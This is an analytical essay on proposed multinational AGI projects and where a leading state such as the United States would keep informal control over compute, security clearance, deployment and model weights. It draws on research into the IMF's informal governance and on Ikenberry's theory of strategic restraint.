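# Where a leading state would hold control inside a multinational AGI project

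## The proposed joint AGI project and the question about it

A multinational AGI project is a proposal for several governments to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together, under shared rules, instead of leaving it to private companies or one country. AGI here means AI able to do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do. Researchers have published several designs, and most would give the member states some shared say over what the project builds and who may use it. In nearly all of them, the United States would be the strongest member. A treaty can allocate votes, but a member that runs the data centres and vets the engineers may end up with more control than the treaty grants it.

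A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Developers find these numbers through training, in which they pass huge quantities of data through specialised chips and adjust the numbers until the model performs well. The chips and the data centres that house them are the project's compute. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a run ten thousand times larger could be possible by 2030. That run would need tens of millions of top-end chips and about five gigawatts of electricity, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce.

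Deployment is the step after training, when people put the model to use. The developer can keep the weights and sell access over a network, or pass the weights to others who run the model themselves. Weights are a computer file, so anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model, even without a legal right to it. One party can therefore own the weights while another has custody of them, meaning physical and technical possession.

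### Four designs

The most sweeping design is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* as the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Here and below, a consortium is a joint AGI project that several governments own and oversee, and its charter is the treaty or agreement that sets out its formal rules. MAGIC's members would ban everyone else from training runs above a set size. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ operations, and GPT-4's run was already about twenty times larger. Any state could join, and the United States and China might champion the project together. Its scientists would work in one isolated facility on neutral ground, such as Singapore. The proposal does not include a voting rule for the charter, and it deliberately leaves aside whether governments would agree to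 any of this.

"Intelsat for AGI" gives up much of that universality in the hope that Washington might sign. It is named after the US-led consortium that set up the first global communications satellite network. The research organisation Forethought published the plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), as work in progress on a line of research it does not expect to continue. The founders would be the five English-speaking countries that already share intelligence with one another (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that are important to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to improve the odds that China joins later. Other countries and companies could buy shares, but companies would get no votes. The consortium would own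 the models and hire one or more firms, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build them. Votes would follow shareholdings, and the US would hold a majority, which would be enough to decide ordinary business. A short list of major decisions would have a higher threshold.

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" that would join the US government and allied democracies with companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft. He thinks the F-35 fighter programme is a better guide than the usual comparison, the European physics laboratory CERN, because frontier AI has far more military and security value than particle physics. In the F-35 programme, allies help fund a project that Washington leads, and the size of their contribution affects how much technology they receive and how early they get the aircraft. The AI partnership would put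 its main computing clusters inside the United States, where American security agencies would guard them and vet the staff. Belfield thinks it unlikely that members would vote at all. The US government would make the decisions after consulting allies and companies.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) describes a model in which one or more ordinary companies, rather than a consortium, develop AGI. People, funds and governments worldwide buy shares in them, including governments that count as rivals of the United States. A single country might hold up to, say, 20 percent. The host government regulates the companies and promises not to seize them. Bostrom describes this as "basically the status quo", made more open and more secure for investors. The model belongs in the comparison because the American government could control a company on its soil in many of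 the same ways as a consortium there.

| Design | Members | Owner | Who trains the models | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Any state that signs the treaty | Member states collectively | The consortium's own scientists | No voting rule proposed |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Nine founding states; others may buy in | Shareholders, mostly states | Companies under contract | Weighted vote with a US majority; wider consent for major decisions |
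| US-led allied partnership (Belfield) | The United States, allied democracies, companies | Governments and companies as joint investors | Private partners, at US sites | The US government, after consulting the rest |
| Open Global Investment (Bostrom) | No member states; shareholders anywhere | Shareholders | The company or companies | Company management, within the host government's rules |

### Why build it jointly

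Hausenloy and colleagues want a monopoly for safety reasons. A model may acquire dangerous abilities during training, so inspecting it only afterward may be too late. They want constant oversight with the power to stop a run, which they think requires a single facility and a ban on such training everywhere else. Forethought also wants a monopoly, at least for a time, because a developer with no close competitor can slow down when the work becomes dangerous.

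Belfield argues for a joint project partly because computing clusters could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and much of the chip supply chain lies outside the United States, in the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and above all Taiwan. He also argues that rivals have reason to fear that one national leader might secretly decide on a surprise attack with advanced AI, and that they would fear a joint project less because its leader would have to bring allies and companies along. He ranks private, national and US-led allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement, and he says that the field has no consensus on the matter.

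Bostrom doubts that governments could set up a new international body in time, or keep its secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries. Property law, by contrast, already exists, and powerful people already have an interest in defending it. His objection is serious if AGI is close, but it is weaker against Forethought's proposal than against a project open to the whole world. Forethought chose its nine founding countries partly because a small group of states that already trust each other can move faster.

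All three designs that start from American participation face the same difficulty. The United States has to find the terms attractive, and it would be attracted to terms that leave it in charge. Forethought expects that Washington might need only mild pressure to join, because the United States would still control most of what happens.

### What the authors say about domination by one member

Hausenloy and colleagues say little about where a leading state would hold control. The protections they propose are a neutral site and open membership. But they concede that security may require "narrow participation in the most advanced research", with a selection process that weighs expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and national balance. They don't say who would run the security checks.

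Forethought treats domination as a central danger and requires that no single country end up in control of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because that could lead to a world dictatorship. It expects a coalition of democracies to be safer than any one of them, because each member would fear being disempowered by the others and so insist on checks, and because few democratic leaders want to become autocrats. It proposes shut-off switches and divided weights to guard against the United States taking over the data centres once AGI exists. But Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also describes the bargain as letting the United States "call the shots day to day" while the other members influence a small number of decisions. Whether the project prevents domination therefore depends on whether those few decisions stay shared in practice.

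Belfield openly accepts American control and relies on what the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit. Allies would negotiate terms before joining, object when they disagreed, and leave if the project took a direction they could not accept. He acknowledges that this leverage is limited. Allies could withhold chips and start their own project, but those in East Asia depend on the United States for defence against China, and he calls a project without Washington "very much a second-best alternative". He relies on Congress and the courts to guard against misuse, but these are American institutions in which allied governments such as the Dutch or Japanese have no say. He also cites the Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the atomic bomb, as a precedent. Britain and Canada contributed research and some of their scientists but had no part in its decisions, and after the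 war the United States denied them access to the bomb.

Bostrom worries partly about exclusion. If the United States nationalised AGI development, he calculates, 95.8 percent of the world's population would have no ownership or influence. But a private company would still answer to its host government, which could block products, vet technical staff, halt development or restrict sales of advanced AI to other countries. He proposes pledges against expropriation, written into law or treaties where possible. He also proposes spreading data centres over several countries, so that other governments could seize them as a last resort if the US government broke its pledges. He considers the pledges better than nothing, which seems about right, since a later government could withdraw them.

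### No such project exists yet

As of early December 2026, no group of governments has founded a joint AGI project. The closest government initiative announced in 2026 is a European public-private one for research in "sovereign" AI, meaning AI under Europe's own control, which the French government presented on 2 December in Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reported that seven countries back it, with public computing time and 800 million euros in private commitments over five years. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the laboratory will work on frontier models, has more than a billion euros in initial funding and should open in the second quarter of 2027. It aims to reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. It does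 not include the leading state, whose informal power would be the hardest to contain in a joint project, and its budget is a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions that Belfield has in mind.

A second European effort is less like the proposed joint AGI project, because companies are building it with government backing. In June the European Commission selected a group led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

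International AI initiatives involving the United States have dealt with science or rules. In October it joined 16 other countries in endorsing an initiative on "Super Intelligence", which IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) describes as a plan to speed up scientific discovery and widen researchers' access to computing. In June the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind presented G7 leaders with a proposal for a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, but the meeting produced nothing binding, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026). In September, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and perhaps an international oversight body, which would inspect models that others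 had built.

Any forecast about control inside a consortium therefore describes what would happen if governments founded one, without estimating how likely that is. Forethought argues that the work should be done early because a shock could suddenly change political opinion, and leaders would then adopt whatever design was available.

### Where would the leading state still decide alone?

If governments set up a consortium whose charter shares power among them, where would the leading state still decide alone? The leading state is the member with the most power and the best alternatives to membership, and the other members are its partners. The answer is easy for Belfield's partnership, where the United States decides by design. It is harder for a charter like Forethought's, which reserves certain decisions for wider agreement, or MAGIC's, which provides for collective control but leaves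 the mechanism open.

The United States is the usual candidate for leading state because it has the companies, energy capacity and security agencies the project would need, and because it could go ahead without partners. Its allies could not easily do the same. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) states that no middle power can individually match American or Chinese AI capabilities. China is the other possible leader, but Belfield would exclude it for fear of espionage, and Forethought would invite it only after the founding because it assumes Washington would refuse to have China as a founder. The United States also has gaps, mostly in chip manufacturing, which give some partners bargaining power that others lack.

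A channel is a place in the project where one state can decide in practice, whatever the charter says. Four channels look most important for AGI. A state with custody of compute can run the data centres, stop them or cut off what they need. The state that handles security clearance can decide who may work on the project and see its secrets. A government with emergency authority over deployment can block or commandeer a finished model on the ground that there is no time for the normal procedure. A state that controls the model weights and results can decide who runs the model and who learns what it has found.

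## Informal governance: how a state with 17 percent of the votes can run an organisation

The political scientist Randall Stone has tried to work out whether, and how often, a leading state uses such channels in an older organisation, the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. In return, borrowers promise policy reforms, such as a ceiling on debt or the sale of a state company, which economists call conditionality. The United States holds about 17 percent of the votes and a loan needs a simple majority, so under the formal rules it can neither approve nor block a loan alone. Yet Stone said in a talk on his 2011 book that the United States "runs the show", according to a summary by the academic network PONARS Eurasia.

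### Two sets of rules

Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, calls his theory informal governance. He argues that an international organisation is worth having only if states join it willingly, so every member must expect to gain over the long run, even if it sometimes loses. Strong states are harder to satisfy than weak ones because they have better outside options, meaning what a state could get by leaving or never joining. Extra votes provide part of the additional benefit that strong states require, and informal influence provides the rest.

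The organisation runs on both formal and informal rules. The formal rules cover who makes proposals, who votes and what happens by default. The informal rules are habits outside the charter that let the leading state intervene when it cares enough about a decision.

The United States usually has no reason to intervene in the IMF's decisions. The IMF's large shareholders all want prudent budgets and open markets, and the IMF recruits staff who want the same, so no government gains much by checking each loan. The United States steps in when an ally runs out of money and its collapse would hurt American strategic interests more than a lax loan would hurt the American interest in a well-run IMF. It gets an exception for the ally and then withdraws. Stone calls this arrangement conditional delegation. The staff have wide authority, on the understanding that the leading state may take temporary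 control, known as an override, when its core interests are at stake.

Partners put up with overrides because, if they insisted on the letter of the charter, the United States would act elsewhere and they would lose its resources. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), Stone argues that a state with attractive alternatives cannot commit itself to rules that hurt it when it cares intensely about the outcome. His example is the United Nations Security Council, which Washington sidelined when it failed to support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq. Partners also save effort by leaving supervision to Washington, much as small investors let one active minority shareholder supervise a company. They can do this because their interests match American ones in most cases.

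Overrides use up goodwill. If the leading state intervenes too often, the others stop gaining from membership, and the organisation loses its value to the leading state as well. Partners can also protect themselves in advance. Stone argues that when they expect a lasting conflict of interest with the strongest member, they delegate less and keep the organisation weak. He points to the World Trade Organization, which can judge disputes under existing rules but cannot make new rules. By the same reasoning, governments that expected to disagree with Washington about AGI for decades would be unwise to give a consortium's staff much authority.

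### The levers at the IMF

That explains why partners might allow control, but not how 17 percent of the votes could produce it. Stone traces the control to the IMF's ordinary procedures, some of which appear designed to keep governments out.

The managing director, who heads the IMF, proposes loans to the Executive Board, where directors represent the member governments. The staff have by then agreed the terms with the borrower, so the directors may not amend them, and their decisions are almost always unanimous. Weisbrot (2016) cites 1998 testimony to Congress by Karin Lissakers, then the American director, that the Board had held only 12 formal votes in its last 2,000 funding decisions. Formally, the managing director can pick the proposal he likes best among those the Board would accept. In practice, a government that influences his choice before the meeting gains this power, because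 the other directors cannot amend the proposal. Directors who dislike it mostly abstain, following what Stone, as reported by PONARS Eurasia, calls a "norm of deference".

Secrecy helps the United States in a similar way, because it can learn more than other governments about the IMF's negotiations. Directors do not see the briefs that set the limits for IMF negotiators, or the confidential reports that the negotiators write afterwards. This is sensible, since a director who knew the staff's bottom line might pass it to the borrower. But the American director routinely interviews the heads of IMF missions before and after they travel to Latin America, and senior US Treasury officials worked on the details of the negotiations during the crises in Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and Korea.

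The IMF's headquarters are in Washington, which makes informal conversations easy for the United States. The United States also has a larger diplomatic corps than other members, important banks with their own contacts, and the currency in which most countries hold their reserves. Other members could take part informally too, but they rarely do, apart from France and Britain, which intervene for some of their former African colonies. When Japan tried to influence the Indonesian and Korean programmes, the United States firmly rebuffed it. Size alone does not bring influence. Stone remarked in his talk that Belgium had more clout at the IMF than China.

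In a big crisis, the IMF's leading shareholders make the decision outside the boardroom. Stone (2008), in *The Informal Governance of the Fund*, a summary written for the IMF's own evaluation office, reviewed six crises between 1995 and 2001. He found that these shareholders settled the size of each loan through informal consultation, usually in a conference call between deputy finance ministers of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies. The United States played a central part every time, but Stone found that its preferences in most cases did not differ much from those of the other G7 governments or the IMF staff. The six crises are therefore better evidence of where decisions are made than of one state overruling the rest.

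### What the loan records show

Stone's 2008 article on conditionality tests the theory more strictly, because it examines predictions that a simpler account of American power would not make. The theory predicts that American influence will soften loan terms, since the United States intervenes to do an ally a favour. This influence should help only countries that matter to Washington, and only when they are in trouble, because a government will not use up American goodwill on a loan it could do without.

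Stone used the IMF's records for the 96 countries that took part in its programmes between 1992 and 2002. The database sorts loan conditions into 19 categories, such as limits on the budget deficit, bank reform and privatisation, and he counted how many categories the IMF would check at each review. The count was six in an average month. It measures how much of a government's policy the loan conditions cover, but not how harsh each condition is.

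A simple comparison of countries with many and few conditions would mislead, because the terms of a loan depend on how badly each side wants it. Stone therefore first estimated both sides' willingness from 14,440 monthly observations of countries that had no programme already running. A programme starts only if the government applies and the IMF approves. When none starts, an observer cannot tell who refused. The statistical model treats the two decisions as separate and linked:

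P(programme starts) = Φ(X_G·β_G, X_I·β_I; ρ)

Here X_G and X_I are the facts that affect the government's and the IMF's decisions respectively, the βs are their estimated weights, ρ is the correlation between the unexplained parts of the two decisions, and Φ is the joint normal distribution. To separate the two decisions, Stone had to assume that some facts affect only one of them. In the model, income per head and a recent election affect only the government's decision, while American aid and the quality of the country's administration affect only the IMF's. The assumption about aid is open to doubt, since the United States might also encourage a country it supports to apply.

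The model yields a probability that each government wants a loan and a probability that the IMF is willing to lend. Stone took these as measures of bargaining power and fed them into his second step, which explains the number of condition categories at 2,794 dates when the IMF's records changed. His main estimates are these:

| Factor | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| The country receives US aid | IMF approval 39 percent more likely |
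| The country receives aid from other rich democracies | No detectable effect on approval |
| More US aid*, borrower highly vulnerable and well administered | One-third fewer condition categories |
| More US aid*, borrower not vulnerable and badly administered | About 20 percent more categories |
| Greater financial vulnerability, no US aid | No effect on the number of categories |
| A more democratic government* | 8 percent fewer categories |

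*An increase of one standard deviation, a usual measure of a typical difference between cases.

The leniency comes entirely from the combination of American aid and financial trouble. In Stone's fuller model, the effect of one more unit of aid on the logarithm of the expected number of categories is roughly

0.002 − 0.000014·T − 0.000027·D − 0.000043·S + 0.00036·W

where T is trade as a percentage of national income, D is the percentage of export earnings that goes on debt payments, S is the percentage of foreign debt due within a year, and W is an index of weak administration. Take a country of average administrative quality (W = 0) with T at 67, D at 18 and S at 10, which are about the average values for borrowers. The three negative terms then add up to 0.0019 and almost exactly cancel the 0.002. Above those levels aid brings fewer conditions, and below them more, perhaps because the staff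 use the chance to set firm terms while Washington is not looking. Stone cautions that few loans fall into the low-vulnerability group.

This pattern is hard to explain by some hidden trait of countries that receive American aid, because the trait would have to matter only when a country was short of money. The evidence that Washington does less for badly administered states is weaker. That estimate has a p-value of 0.15, which means that chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in seven.

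The United States has also used its influence to demand more of borrowers. In the summary for the evaluation office, Stone reports that the United States took the lead in setting structural conditions (demands for changes to economic institutions) in Indonesia and Korea in 1997. The loans to both countries were among the IMF's most prominent.

### Mexico, January 1995

The Mexican crisis of 1994–95 is the best-documented override, or near-override, in the IMF's history. According to *Tequila Hangover*, a chapter of the IMF's official history, the organisation learned of the crisis by accident. On the night of 19 December 1994, Stanley Fischer, the IMF's second-in-command, was on the phone with a US Treasury official about the Middle East when the official mentioned that Mexico would devalue the peso the next day. The Mexican government had kept the Treasury informed but had not thought to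 tell the IMF.

The devaluation failed to calm investors, and within two days Mexico had to let the currency float. By 22 December the peso had lost 28 percent of its value. The government had sold large amounts of short-term debt linked to the dollar, and in early January its officials calculated that 40 to 50 billion dollars of foreign debt would soon fall due, when the country had almost no reserves. Mexico and the Treasury first tried to manage without an IMF loan, which Mexican officials thought would humiliate a country that had just joined the club of rich economies. But no government, including the American one, would lend until the IMF had vouched for Mexico's policies. On 6 January 1995 Mexico asked for help.

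In 1995 the IMF's management expected to lend Mexico no more than about 2.5 billion dollars, equal to the country's quota, its financial stake in the Fund. Most of the rescue was to come from the US Treasury, which announced on 12 January that it would ask Congress to guarantee 40 billion dollars of loans. European directors at the IMF were not persuaded by the case for an unusually large loan. Most doubted that the crisis would spread, and the German director argued that if Argentina was at risk, the IMF should lend to Argentina. By 26 January Michel Camdessus, the managing director, was nonetheless ready to ask the Board for 7.8 billion dollars, three times the quota.

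Then, on the evening of 30 January, the American plan collapsed when the Speaker of the House of Representatives told the White House that he was withdrawing the guarantees to avoid certain defeat. Around midnight President Clinton agreed to lend 20 billion dollars from a Treasury fund that he could use without Congress. At one in the morning Lawrence Summers of the Treasury called Fischer to say that the administration would announce the smaller sum at nine. Fischer begged for a delay because he feared that Mexico would default that day, but Summers thought a delay was impossible.

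Before seven, Camdessus had decided to ask the Board for 17.8 billion dollars, almost seven times Mexico's quota and three times the largest commitment the IMF had ever made. He told Robert Rubin, the US Treasury secretary, by telephone, and Rubin asked whether he could deliver such a loan. Camdessus replied that the directors would have to approve it if they wanted to keep him as managing director. Meanwhile, an official at the US Federal Reserve had asked the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to double its loan to 10 billion dollars.

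The Board met an hour earlier than usual, on a day when it did not normally sit. The British and German directors led a bitter reaction because it seemed to them that Camdessus had committed the IMF after consulting only the Americans. He asked whether anyone thought he had a choice. The Board approved the loan on 1 February, and 7.8 billion dollars of it became available immediately (IMF 2015). GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, put the whole package at up to 48.8 billion dollars and described the United States as its organiser.

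Much of this fits Stone's theory. An important neighbour was in acute need, a few people made the decision by telephone, and the Board met to approve it. The origin of the 17.8 billion figure fits less well, because the official history credits it to Camdessus, the head of the IMF, who thought of it after the Treasury had told Fischer that nothing more could be done. A leading state can apparently get an exception without asking for one. Washington influenced the outcome by choosing how much it would contribute and when markets would hear of it, after which Camdessus saw only one way to avoid a disaster.

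### Rival explanations

Some critics think the theory understates American control. In Weisbrot's account, the IMF was simply Washington's main instrument for steering economic policy in poorer countries. It worked because other lenders, from the World Bank to the governments of rich countries, would refuse money to any country that had not satisfied the IMF. He recalls that in 1997 Japan proposed a separate Asian fund of 100 billion dollars, with Chinese support, and that the US Treasury quickly blocked it. Stone objects that this view cannot explain why weak states join. Weisbrot's account implies that they join because a government facing a cartel of lenders has little choice.

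After the crises of the 1990s, many countries built up their own reserves so that they would not need the IMF again, and according to Weisbrot its outstanding loans fell from 110 billion dollars to 17 billion in the four years to late 2007. Stone interprets this decline as the penalty for abusing informal influence. Lending recovered to 125 billion by 2011, after the global financial crisis, although Weisbrot argues that the IMF never regained its influence over middle-income countries. On either reading, the penalty came slowly and from governments that had found an alternative to the IMF. Partners in an AGI consortium could impose a similar penalty only if they had another source of advanced AI.

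Other critics, including Roland Vaubel, worry more about the IMF's staff than about the US Treasury. They argue that the staff are beyond the members' control and pile on conditions to increase their own importance. If so, the IMF should demand the most from the most desperate borrowers. Stone found instead that governments his model rated as eager for a loan faced fewer conditions than reluctant ones, and that financial vulnerability never added any. Poor countries did face more conditions, but he doubts that weak bargaining power explains this, since poor countries are also the eager ones. His evidence covers only the number of categories of conditions, so it does not exclude other kinds of bureaucratic self-interest. Mexico's case also showed that a determined managing director can matter a great deal, at least when he and Washington want the same thing.

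The most serious challenge comes from Mark Copelovitch, who thinks that formal votes still explain a good deal. In *The International Monetary Fund in the Global Economy*, he drew on 197 IMF programmes and case studies of Mexico and Korea to argue that the IMF responds to the major financial powers as a group and to the goals of its staff. Copelovitch and Powers (2021), in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics*, add that the American veto covers only special decisions that need 85 percent of the votes, such as changes to the IMF's charter, so it doesn't cover loans. In 1989 Washington strongly supported a 40 percent increase in a loan to Mexico, but Britain and Germany opposed it and the IMF postponed the increase.

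Copelovitch and Powers's paper is the fullest test since Stone's book. It covers 159 countries, with loan data from 1974 to 2014 and data on loan conditions from 1980. Earlier researchers had usually measured a country's closeness to the United States by its votes in the UN General Assembly. Copelovitch and Powers compared that measure with two others, the treaties a country had joined and the international organisations it belonged to. They then reran every test, replacing closeness to the United States with closeness to the average of the five largest shareholders (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain).

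Countries closer to the United States did not consistently do better. When closeness was measured by UN votes, a country one standard deviation further from the United States was about 3.5 percentage points less likely to start a programme in a given year, but distance from the five-country average predicted this slightly better. When it was measured by treaties, countries further from the United States were about 6 points more likely to get a programme, and their programmes were around 60 percent larger. Closeness measured by shared membership of international organisations had no link to either outcome. Only the results on conditionality were roughly what Stone would predict. Countries further from the United States faced more conditions on three of the four measures (UN votes, treaties, membership of all international organisations, and membership of the more intrusive ones). Distance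 from the five countries together had a similar effect on two of those three.

This weakens the idea of constant American control more than it weakens Stone's theory, in which favours go only to important countries in trouble. Copelovitch and Powers average over all borrowers, in good times and bad. Closeness is also a poor proxy for importance, as they say of UN votes. In Stone's estimates UN voting has no effect at either step, and his result depends on American aid, which they did not test. The overlap of interests among the largest shareholders is harder for him to answer. Between 1983 and 2003 the five largest shareholders' voting affinities with borrowers were correlated at 0.75 to 0.94, so what looks like an American favour may often be one that all five wanted to grant. Stone found that other rich countries' aid made no difference to approval, which is evidence against that explanation,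 but it is a single result.

Copelovitch and Powers also read Mexico differently, arguing that the Europeans gave way because the United States had shown that it could not do more on its own, and the IMF filled the gap. The timing supports them, since the IMF's share more than doubled within hours of the failure in Congress. In Stone's theory, a strong outside option gives a state informal influence, yet here the American option had just shrunk. He does allow for something similar, noting that the IMF is valuable to a president partly because it can lend without congressional approval. A leading state may therefore lean hardest on a joint organisation when its own legislature has blocked it from acting alone.

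For an AGI consortium, the disagreement matters most for the few decisions that require more than a simple majority. Under a plan like Forethought's, the United States would already outvote everyone else on ordinary business, and both theories predict that it would get its way. If Copelovitch is right, a voting threshold that Washington cannot reach alone would protect the partners. If Stone is right, it would protect them only until the stakes were high enough. The outcome would then depend on who wrote the proposal, who had the information and who could act before the vote.

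## Strategic restraint, and a forecast built from both theories

Stone mainly explains how a leading state gets around rules it has accepted. G. John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton, asks why a state strong enough to ignore rules would agree to any. His answer, which he calls strategic restraint, is that the leading state limits its own power in return for a lasting order that other states consent to. If he is right, a well-drafted charter could restrain the United States even when it badly wants its way, and partners should use their bargaining power to shape its wording.

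### Why a dominant state might accept limits

Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, studied the settlements that followed great wars, above all those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A major war leaves the winner with a windfall of power. It can dominate weaker states, using its greater resources to prevail in every dispute; it can abandon them; or it can build an order that keeps their allegiance. Weaker states have reason to fear both domination and abandonment, so the winner can build such an order only if it convinces them that it will do neither.

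To reassure its partners, the leading state agrees to act through joint institutions, whose rules restrict it to some degree. The partners commit themselves to policies that it favours and that will be hard to drop later, which Ikenberry calls lock-in. The leading state gives up gains it could seize now for benefits that should outlast its dominance, and it spends less on forcing others to comply. The partners get some protection against arbitrary treatment and a voice, meaning regular channels for influencing the strongest member. A wide gap in power makes the deal more attractive to both sides, since the leading state has more to offer and the partners have more to fear.

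Ikenberry compares such an order to a national constitution. He says constitutions "limit the returns to power", since a party that wins an election may govern but may not abolish its opponents. Losers accept defeat because they expect their losses to be "limited and temporary". An AGI consortium might not be able to promise the same to members that lose out.

Ikenberry's strongest case is the United States after the Second World War. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the IMF, the World Bank, the United Nations, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. In his account, Washington tried to lock other states in while keeping itself as free as possible, but the institutions still set some limits on American power.

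He also argues that democracies can bind themselves more credibly than other states. Ikenberry (2005) explains in *Power and liberal order* that the United States makes foreign policy through open and fairly regular procedures, so allies get fewer surprises and can lobby the people who decide. In 1815, the powers discussed a general security guarantee, but it failed mainly because undemocratic governments could not make binding commitments. The Russian tsar's eccentric personal diplomacy made matters worse. Most of the Western powers in 1919 were democracies, but Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and the allies' conflicting interests still ruined that year's settlement. An AGI project would reassure partners less than NATO or the IMF did, because classification would hide much of what American officials were deciding.

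Ikenberry's 2019 preface to a new edition, which appears in Polish in *Po zwycięstwie*, gives an example that closely resembles a joint AGI project. France feared a recovering Germany after the war, so the two countries and their neighbours put coal and steel, which armies depended on, under common ownership and management. This made it hard for Germany to rearm alone. But Germany was a defeated country, and the United States was guaranteeing Europe's security. The example is good evidence that joint ownership can restrain a state that others are able to restrain, but it doesn't show that joint ownership can restrain the guarantor.

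### Can institutions bind the strong?

Randall Schweller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, admired Ikenberry's history but doubted his main idea, that organisations such as NATO and the World Trade Organization limit a dominant power. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) argued that an institution can bind weak states if it is a tool of strong ones, but has no means of binding strong states if it is independent of them. Jervis, Nau and Schweller (2002) went on to debate this dilemma in *Institutionalized Disagreement*. Schweller thought that America's allies did not combine against it after the Cold War because they trusted its intentions, and that the durability of Western institutions was "a consequence, not a cause, of peace".

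Robert Jervis, writing in the same exchange, conceded that an institution will not stop a major power whose leaders have decided that their interests require breaking the rules. But he argued that it can influence what those leaders want and what tools they have years before they make that decision. Germany has no nuclear weapons partly because NATO met many of West Germany's needs for security and status during the Cold War. Jervis also cited research by Jeffrey Legro on chemical weapons in the Second World War. The British, German and American armed forces had neglected these weapons between the wars, so their leaders found them much less attractive when war came.

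Schweller replied that this kind of influence is hard to disprove, since a defender can always claim that states would have broken more rules without the institution. As a test, he proposed that if Jervis was right, states should break an institution's rules less often over time, even while the leading state declines. He also listed what the supposedly restrained United States had done since the Cold War, including the enlargement of NATO and military action in Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and the Balkans.

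In this exchange, Jervis's point about tools matters most for a charter. A vote may not stop a determined government, but earlier choices about where equipment is located and who can operate it will affect what that government can do. His other mechanisms, such as habit and the growth of interest groups that favour an institution, take decades to work, and a consortium racing to build AGI might have only a few years.

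American compliance with international institutions may also reflect which ones the United States chose to join. Ikenberry (2018), in *Why the Liberal World Order Will Survive*, notes that the United States embraced the United Nations, the IMF and the World Trade Organization but never ratified the Law of the Sea Convention, and is the only country that has not ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child. A government that joins only institutions whose rules it expects to accept will appear to be bound by them, whether or not it is.

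### American conduct since 2001

Ikenberry has since weakened his claim. The 2003 Iraq war persuaded him that Washington could step outside the postwar rules when it wanted to. In the 2019 preface he therefore separates a strong version of his theory, in which the United States had bound itself so tightly that it could hardly break away, from a weak version, in which it can break away but loses legitimacy and cooperation. He finds the weak version more plausible, and reads George W. Bush's second term as a partial retreat from acting unilaterally because the damage had become clear.

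Donald Trump's first term led him to concede more. He wrote that his theory had left out domestic politics and had assumed that the strongest state would always want to shape the world around it. He also noted that NATO had survived and that most of the postwar institutions still worked with American participation.

The second Trump administration is a harder test. In a 6 February 2026 interview, *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0* (Maben, 2026), Ikenberry said that Washington had gone from stepping back from leadership to trying to dismantle the system. He pointed to Marco Rubio's January 2025 confirmation hearing for secretary of state, where Rubio argued that the old order no longer served the United States because others were using it against the country. Ikenberry thought the order was more likely to collapse than he had in 2018, but he expected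 most of the institutions to survive.

He gave NATO as an example of both the strength and the weakness of formal rules. A president needs an act of Congress to withdraw from the alliance, but can severely weaken it without one. Similarly, a consortium's charter could forbid the United States to leave for ten years and still be unable to make it share its best engineers.

Ikenberry also expects distrust to outlast this president. Allies have now seen such a president return to office, and they will worry that it could happen again whatever the next administration promises. He thinks Congress would have to curb government by executive order before American commitments became credible again.

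This is one scholar's reading of events, and he clearly dislikes the policy. But the evidence goes against his theory, which makes his account easier to believe. The strong version of the theory looks wrong, and the weak version is only partly right, since the United States does seem to be losing trust, but that did not deter it. Schweller's view of whether institutions bind holds up better. His explanation for why allies felt safe is less reassuring now, because it relied on their confidence in American intentions, which Ikenberry thinks they have lost.

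Stone's theory also has trouble explaining these events. In his account, the leading state hands control back because it wants the organisation to keep working. An administration that regards the organisation as a burden has no such reason to limit itself.

### Where the two theories part

Stone's theory and the strong version of Ikenberry's make opposite predictions about a crisis. Ikenberry expects limits to hold under strain, because each year of cooperation increases what a state would lose by breaking away. Stone expects them to hold in ordinary times and give way when the leading state's stakes are high. The weak version of Ikenberry's theory is much closer to Stone's, since in both a strong state can break the rules but will lose something by doing so.

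Ikenberry and Stone would still give a drafter different advice. For Ikenberry, firm limits persuade weaker states to join, so a drafter following him would write a strict rule against unilateral action. Stone worries more about losing the strongest state. *Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone, 2013) briefly argues that organisations should make informal meddling difficult enough to keep it from becoming routine, but not so difficult that the leading state loses interest. A drafter following Stone would expect a strict rule to push Washington into acting out of sight or leaving the project.

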